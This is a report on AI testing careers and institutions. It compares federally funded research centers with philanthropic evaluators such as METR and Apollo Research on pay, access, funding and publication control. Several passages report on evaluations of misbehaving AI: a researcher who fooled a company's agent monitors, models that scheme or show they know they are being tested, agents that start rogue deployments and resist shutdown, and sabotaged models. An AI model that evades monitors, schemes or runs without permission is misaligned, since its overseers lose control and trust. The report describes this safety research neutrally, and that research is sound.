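Companies face a similar constraint. Booz Allen lists "contract-specific affordability" among the factors that determine salary, so two engineers with the same skills may earn different amounts if their clients have different budgets.

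### Layoffs and hiring

Cleared engineers are scarce, but they can still lose their jobs. The number of people doing R&D at FFRDCs fell by 6,446, or 6.3%, in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

| R&D staff at FFRDCs | FY 2022 | FY 2024 | FY 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 47,970 | 47,871 | 45,978 | −4.0% |
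| Technicians | 25,921 | 25,514 | 23,487 | −7.9% |
| Support staff | 26,506 | 29,327 | 26,801 | −8.6% |
| All | 100,397 | 102,712 | 96,266 | −6.3% |

Researchers, the group that includes most AI testers, lost the smallest share. The total workforce ended the year at about 76,500 full-time equivalents, almost the same as in 2022, so the fall looks more like a reversal of recent growth than a collapse. The fall includes retirements, unfilled vacancies and moves to other work as well as layoffs, and the survey does not count AI staff separately.

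MITRE made some of the most visible cuts, announcing 442 layoffs in Virginia in spring 2025 after the administration's cost-cutting drive canceled more than $28 million of its contracts. At the average FFRDC cost per person, $28 million pays for about 67 people for a year, so the canceled contracts alone probably do not explain the layoffs. The wider drop in R&D at MITRE's civilian centers fits the number better, since the $208 million they lost that fiscal year would have paid for about 500 people.

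The loss of the Pentagon test office's contracts had already put jobs at the Institute for Defense Analyses at risk. Across the government, agencies committed $16.5 billion to R&D contracts in fiscal year 2025, 23% less than the year before, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science*. The partnership campaigns for the civil service and openly opposes the cuts, but it also reports that R&D contract commitments at NIST more than doubled. An engineer's prospects therefore depend a good deal on which agency pays for the work.

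Employers were still hiring for AI security in 2026. Oak Ridge was recruiting a leader for a newly formed group that would study attacks on AI systems and then hire its own staff. Many openings replace people who have left, so hiring does not prove that the workforce is growing. An employer can also have too many people in one field and too few in another, as MITRE did. An engineer laid off from a health project may lack both the skills and the clearance for an intelligence job.

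Some jobs are fixed-term. Livermore's machine learning researcher position lasts up to six years, and its postdoctoral position at most three. A regular staff job nominally lasts longer, but it also depends on customers continuing to pay.

### Pay compared with government and AI companies

Most federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, while MITRE's range for a policy expert goes up to almost $287,000 and APL's for a test engineer to $245,000. Centers and contractors can therefore outbid the government for experienced people. The advantage is smaller for beginners. MIT Lincoln Laboratory offers recent graduates $116,400 to $140,000 in *AI/ML Engineering*, and experienced hires up to $182,200.

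AI companies pay far more. The Federation of American Scientists says these companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal maximum, which would be nearly $400,000, almost three times what Livermore pays its postdoctoral AI safety researcher. Company pay may include shares and bonuses, so the salary gap is probably smaller, but it is still large enough to influence where people work. Centers can offer other attractions, such as classified problems and, in some jobs, the freedom to publish.

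The pay gap does not show how many testers leave for AI companies, and the FFRDC survey counts the people who remain, not where the others went. Figures for the government's own losses are clearer, but they don't show how many people left for AI companies either. The Partnership for Public Service reports that 10,109 employees with PhDs in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left federal jobs from December 2024 to the end of 2025. Many feared dismissal, disagreed with policy or took buyouts, so a better offer from industry was only one possible reason.

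These departures can hurt a test even if the center keeps all its engineers, because the agency needs someone who can judge the report. Before signing a long task order, an official could ask the center how many of its AI testers left in the past two years and where they went, and ask the same about the official's own office.

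## Comparing this work with philanthropically funded AI governance

Philanthropically funded organizations study some of the same problems as the federally funded centers, such as whether a model can hide what it is doing. They are accountable to different people and have access to different confidential information. Engineers can test AI at these organizations without waiting eight months for a clearance.

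### METR, Apollo Research and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), people from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of the free access they give it to their models.

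METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a machine-written profile, gives revenue of $13.6 million and an operating budget of $8.2 million for 2025. These figures need checking, but they are plausible for an organization of that size. MITRE's six centers spend the equivalent of METR's operating budget on R&D in about 31 hours, but METR's revenue was larger than the $10 million a year that the Commerce Department's CAISI receives to test frontier models.

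Apollo Research, based mainly in London, is best known for testing whether AI systems scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It used to be a nonprofit project, but in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because it expected demand for its tests to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and now sells Watcher, a program that monitors AI agents. Donors still support some of its research and governance work, but the company now has more in common with a specialist contractor than with METR.

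Apollo Research's *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, an advertisement for a job starting in the third quarter of 2026, reports about 35 staff in London and elsewhere in Europe. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the company had three people in its new San Francisco office in May and aimed to have at least ten there by the end of the year.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, study technical standards, controls on computing power and international agreements. Open Philanthropy (2024), a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $828,049 in April 2024 for IAPS's salaries and running costs. That would pay for about two people for a year at the average FFRDC cost. The grant is a poor guide to IAPS's current budget because it is old and IAPS had other income. Longterm Wiki, which checks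 statements about AI organizations against the organizations' own pages, also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, allied governments and individual donors as IAPS funders. IAPS mostly writes analysis, so a study and analysis center is a better comparison than a test laboratory.

| | Centers and national laboratories | METR | Apollo Research | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | Mostly the customer, with the sponsor's approval | Its staff | Its staff and its clients | Its staff |
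| Who pays | Federal agencies | Donors, and governments to a small extent | Clients, investors and some donors | Foundations, allied governments and individuals |
| Classified facts | Yes, for cleared staff | Not as part of its published work | Not as part of its published work | Not as part of its published work |
| Unreleased models | Sometimes, through agreements with developers | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, if the developer agrees | Rarely needed |
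| Who can hold back a publication | The center and the agency | METR, and the developer for its own secrets | Apollo, and the developer for its own secrets | IAPS |
| Size | MITRE: $2,288 million of R&D in fiscal year 2025 | $8.2 million budget in 2025 | About 35 staff in Europe in 2026 | One grant of $0.8 million in 2024 |

### Who chooses the question

A center's customer usually chooses the research question and pays for the work. Gallo describes critics of the Energy Department who want to return to an older arrangement, in which the government sets the direction and the laboratory decides how to pursue it. In AI testing, the customer often decides both the direction and the method. If an Army office orders a count of the vehicles a model misses, an engineer who suspects that future models will learn to produce the results testers want has no task order for studying that possibility.

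Internal research money is the main way around this. The national laboratories call it laboratory-directed research and development. Staff propose projects, the laboratory's managers choose among them and the Energy Department checks the choices. For the nuclear weapons laboratories, the Atomic Energy Defense Act sets the amount at 5% to 7% of the money the department gives them for national security work. Applied to Los Alamos's R&D total of $4,077 million, those rates would give $204 million to $285 million a year. The law applies the rates to a different base, so this is only a rough guide, but even the lower figure is about 25 times METR's budget.

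The laboratories raise this money by adding a charge to their projects, including work for other agencies. If the Army office hired Sandia, a few percent of its payment would support research the office did not choose. This money can produce useful AI tests. Los Alamos, for example, used its own research funds for its biology study with OpenAI, so no outside sponsor had to commission it.

Defense centers have such money too. Lincoln Laboratory had its own line in the Pentagon's research budget in the late 2010s, worth roughly $50 million a year, and MITRE and the Applied Physics Laboratory also fund projects their staff propose. AI testing competes for all these funds with fields such as materials, sensors and space.

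Federally funded R&D at FFRDCs as a whole has shifted toward practical work. According to Gallo, basic research fell from 38% of this R&D in fiscal year 2007 to 21% in 2024, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%. Sponsors may be asking for results sooner, but the figures don't show who chose the projects.

Donors can also choose the question, by paying for one project and not another. Epoch AI's *Funders* is a rare record of how often they do this. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, and Coefficient Giving is its largest listed supporter in 2026. The foundation gave it $2.7 million in March for a public tracker of data centers, $600,000 in July for computing and $22.7 million in October for general support. About 87% of that money had no set topic, which gives the staff a lot of freedom to choose what they work on until they need another grant.

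### Access and speed

METR leaves classified questions to the government but has its own secrecy system. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This resembles the government's rule that cleared people see only what their job requires, but it rests on METR's own policy and its agreements with developers rather than on secrecy laws.

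METR has much better access to unreleased models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and told it how they used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's own agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors, because their reasoning is visible in a way that a person's is not. No FFRDC appears to have published a test with comparable access to a developer.

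Access can also be brief. Apollo Research had access to a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo's results for another model, listed as Argon, show why that reasoning matters. Argon misbehaved less than its predecessors, but its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and in one case included a greeting to evaluators who might be reading it. Apollo was therefore less confident that the improvement was real.

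In November 2026 Apollo Research announced a pilot with OpenAI that would involve six evaluators over four months, covering training, testing and use inside the company. If all six work full time, the pilot will take two staff-years, or about $832,000 at the average FFRDC cost. Four months is a large improvement on three days, but evaluators can do this work only if a company invites them in.

Nonprofits can publish quickly once they have access. METR finished an assessment of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 and published it on November 5, whereas Los Alamos published its study of o1 a year after the model's release. The comparison is a little unfair because Los Alamos needed time to train volunteers and grow bacteria. The government can also move fast when its own staff do the testing, as CAISI did with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

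### Who can hold back a publication

Most people who test AI for the Defense Department need permission to publish, even if the work is unclassified. The first page of the assurance framework by Kapusta and colleagues lists two approvals. The Defense Department's Office of Prepublication and Security Review cleared the paper on March 11, 2025, as case 25-T-1410, and MITRE, which employs the lead author, approved it separately as case 25-0757. The page lists no case number from the Applied Physics Laboratory, where one author works.

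Authors generally send a finished draft to their employer, which checks it for confidential information belonging to customers or suppliers. Government reviewers then look for secrets and for conflicts with official policy. They can clear the draft, ask for changes or refuse. They don't test whether the method works, so a release number is not a scientific endorsement. Readers also can't tell from the numbers on the framework whether anyone asked the authors to remove something.

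METR may need a company's permission to publish, though not the government's. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk.

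This is a serious limit on a report meant to let outsiders judge a company. METR partly addressed it by negotiating the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether any finding depended heavily on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, though they still have to trust METR's account of what it showed. An official could similarly require a center to say in the public version where a review has removed something that affects the conclusions.

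Evaluators also choose to withhold some of their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) assigns every new project the highest level of secrecy by default, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so. Apollo reasons that some research on dangerous behavior could help the wrong people.

### A report nobody ordered and one made for a sponsor

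On November 20, 2026, METR published an update to its best-known measurement, the AI time horizon, without a request from any agency. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated time horizons on a set of mostly software tasks. They found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

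METR's earlier estimate was a doubling about every seven months over six years, according to METR's *Why donate?*. The difference is large. Over one year, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, while one of 3.6 months multiplies it by about ten:

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) = 10.1

If that pace continues, an agency that needs a year to arrange a test could be testing AI agents that handle tasks ten times as long as it planned for.

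The update also covered work that is harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence that a model can decide what to test.

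TrojAI, IARPA's program to detect sabotaged models, is a good comparison because it was also a large measurement project. IARPA chose the problem and could pay several teams to build competing detectors and require them all to take the same secret test, which METR has no power to do. The program produced thousands of models that other researchers can use. But IARPA had chosen the subject in 2019, and by the end of the program its testers were warning that large language models had made the traditional methods obsolete.

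METR could change its tasks as models improved, but a trend line that joins old and new tasks depends on how the researchers estimate their difficulty. METR has published a separate note on how much such assumptions affect its results. Neither product can replace the other. The Army office could use METR's trend to decide how often to retest an agent, but not to learn how a system handles trucks in the snow.

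### Whether contract work neglects loss of control

People in philanthropically funded AI governance sometimes complain that contract work ignores the danger they care about most, which is that humans could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Much of the American record fits this complaint. Federal customers mainly pay to find out whether a system makes mistakes, whether an enemy can deceive it and whether it could help someone build a weapon. The June 2026 order on frontier models bases its threshold only on cyberattack capability.

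There are counterexamples, however. An intelligence agency paid for TrojAI's search for a "treacherous turn" in AI agents. Los Alamos has had a group for assessing AI risks since 2024, and Lawrence Livermore has advertised for researchers in AI safety and interpretability. These efforts are small or their results are hard to see. TrojAI's agents operated in simple simulated worlds. Classified programs may include more such work.

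The best counterexamples come from abroad. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, contracted Apollo Research to build tests for deception. The European AI Office pays METR to help with methods of assessing loss-of-control risks. Both contracts are ordinary purchases by a government body. A contract can therefore cover loss of control if the customer wants to know about it, and the gap in the United States probably has more to do with what agencies ask for than with how they buy.

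METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It found that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust versions to become much more plausible within months. The American centers have published nothing that covers rogue deployments in similar depth.

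### Following a sponsor and following a few donors

A center has reason to keep its sponsor happy, and the loss of the Pentagon test office's contracts in 2025 showed how much can depend on one customer. Philanthropic funding can be just as concentrated. Coefficient Giving supports Epoch AI and has supported IAPS. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, another AI safety nonprofit's announcement of its funding commitments for 2025, also lists Coefficient Giving as a principal supporter. The other principal supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which also appear in METR's list.

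Another FAR.AI supporter, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. A long list of funders can therefore make an organization's funding look more varied than it is. METR is in a better position than most, since its funders range well beyond the usual AI safety donors and Impala's profile shows no source that supplied half its revenue.

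METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover investors, who also have an interest in those companies. Jaan Tallinn, the main source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and METR assesses Anthropic. There is no public evidence that his investment affected any finding, and METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict that it can't remove.

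Apollo faces a different financial pressure, because it generally asks the organizations that hire it to pay a market rate. Accountants and many safety inspectors work the same way, and free testing would leave Apollo more dependent on donors. Its rules forbid fees that depend on the result and bar staff from working on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. But a developer that dislikes the findings can hire someone else next time. Apollo also has a financial interest in alarming findings, because frightening reports about AI agents help advertise its product for monitoring them.

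Donors can influence results without giving instructions. They support organizations that share their worries, and those organizations tend to hire people who share them too. Apollo looks for applicants with an "authentic motivation" to work on AI safety, including loss of control. Such people will work hard on the problem, but they may be slow to conclude that it is smaller than they thought.

METR's record is somewhat reassuring because it has published results that an organization seeking only to alarm people would have had little reason to publish. Its risk report found limits to what rogue agents could do, and the November update found that models were poor at designing evaluations. Its earlier randomized trial found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

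A federally funded center probably finds it hardest to report that a customer's favorite program doesn't work, while a donor-funded evaluator probably finds it hardest to report that its central concern is overblown. An official who has work from both on the same subject should give extra weight to what each found against its own interest.

### RAND and the dispute of 2023

RAND runs four FFRDCs and also accepts philanthropic grants for AI research outside them. Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. That is about 6% of what RAND's four centers spent on R&D in fiscal year 2025.

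Politico also reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October. The order required developers to report on their most powerful models, a measure that many people close to the funder favored. Critics saw RAND's role as a way for one wealthy donor to influence the White House through an adviser that officials regarded as neutral. In mid-December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to pay outside organizations, reportedly including RAND, for AI safety research. They complained of a lack of openness and weak scholarship in the field.

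RAND confirmed that its staff had worked on the order, saying they had supplied analysis and language at the White House's request. It maintains that clients, donors and grantors do not influence its findings.

Both accounts can be true. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and some colleagues had worried about advanced AI long before the grants, so the money may have let them do more without changing their views. That is still a form of influence, because advisers with other concerns had no such budget. As with MITRE's advice on incident reports, drafts and correspondence would be needed to show whose idea each clause was.

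President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but RAND kept its four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology uses gifts and RAND's operating income to fund research that no client has commissioned, and it publishes a list of its donors. An official who hires RAND for an AI study should ask which unit will do the work and whether a donor has paid the same people to study the same subject. The FFRDC rules on conflicts of interest apply to the four centers, and the rules for other parts of RAND may be less strict.

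### Fellowships that place people in government

Donors also pay for people to work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, with Open Philanthropy among its main funders, places technology specialists in agencies and congressional offices. In October 2023 Politico criticized the arrangement because the fellows worked on AI policy while a donor with strong views on the subject paid for the program. Horizon denied steering their work. An office with no AI specialist gets one at little cost through the program, but someone outside the office selects that person.

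Older routes into government include the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists there since the 1970s, and TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets an agency borrow staff from universities, FFRDCs and some nonprofits, normally for up to two years. The agency and the home employer agree on who pays the salary.

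The Army office could use an engineer on loan as its in-house expert to judge the test report, but the engineer should not come from the center that wrote it. An office that takes a fellow could reduce the risk of funder influence by choosing the fellow's tasks itself and keeping the fellow away from decisions that affect the fellowship's funders.

### Two candidates

Suppose two people want to test AI, and neither has worked at an AI company. Ellen is a US citizen who has tested radar software for the Navy for six years and holds a current security clearance. Tomás is a Chilean citizen who has just finished a PhD on how language models conceal their reasoning, and he wants to publish.

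Ellen's most obvious choice is the test job at the Applied Physics Laboratory, which pays $100,000 to $245,000. She already knows how to write success criteria and deal with a Navy customer, and her clearance lets her start classified work much sooner than most applicants could. She could see a system improve because of a fault she found, though she might never be able to tell anyone outside about it.

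Moving to METR would be a bigger change. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that can include a coding test, take-home tasks, interviews and a paid trial of about two days, and promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". She would probably earn more and could work on unreleased models. She would have to show that she can build experiments on AI agents, which radar testing may not have taught her, and her clearance would eventually lapse. METR's income depends on donors, although by Impala's figures its 2025 revenue exceeded its budget by $5.4 million, about eight months of spending.

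The laboratory looks like the better choice for Ellen unless she most wants to study frontier models. She can learn to test language models there and apply to METR later, but returning to classified work after a long absence could mean another investigation. Before accepting, she should ask who pays for the test group and what happened to its staff the last time a customer canceled.

Tomás can rule out MITRE's security job and the Applied Physics Laboratory, since both lead to a clearance. The postdoctoral job at Lawrence Livermore, which pays $138,480 a year, is open to him after a background check. Postdoctoral researchers need papers to find their next job, so a supervisor there has good reason to choose topics whose results the laboratory can release. He would have to accept a review of each paper, a three-year limit and little chance of working on the most sensitive problems.

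Apollo Research would give him a closer look at the models he wrote his thesis about. It advertises its roles in London and San Francisco, sponsors visas and does not require a formal background in AI safety. According to *We're hiring*, Apollo cares more about what applicants have built than about their credentials, sets a take-home task of about two hours and aims for new staff to start within three months of applying. His pay might include shares in the company, which would give him a financial interest in how well its monitoring product sells.

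Publishing would be difficult for Tomás at Apollo, because his projects would start at the most restricted level and a developer might remove the most interesting evidence. METR also pays for applicants' work trials, subject to visa restrictions, but developers' secrets make publishing difficult there too. If papers matter most to him, Livermore is the safer choice. If he prefers Apollo for its access, he should ask which of its recent projects stayed private and get a written answer about whether he may publish his first project.
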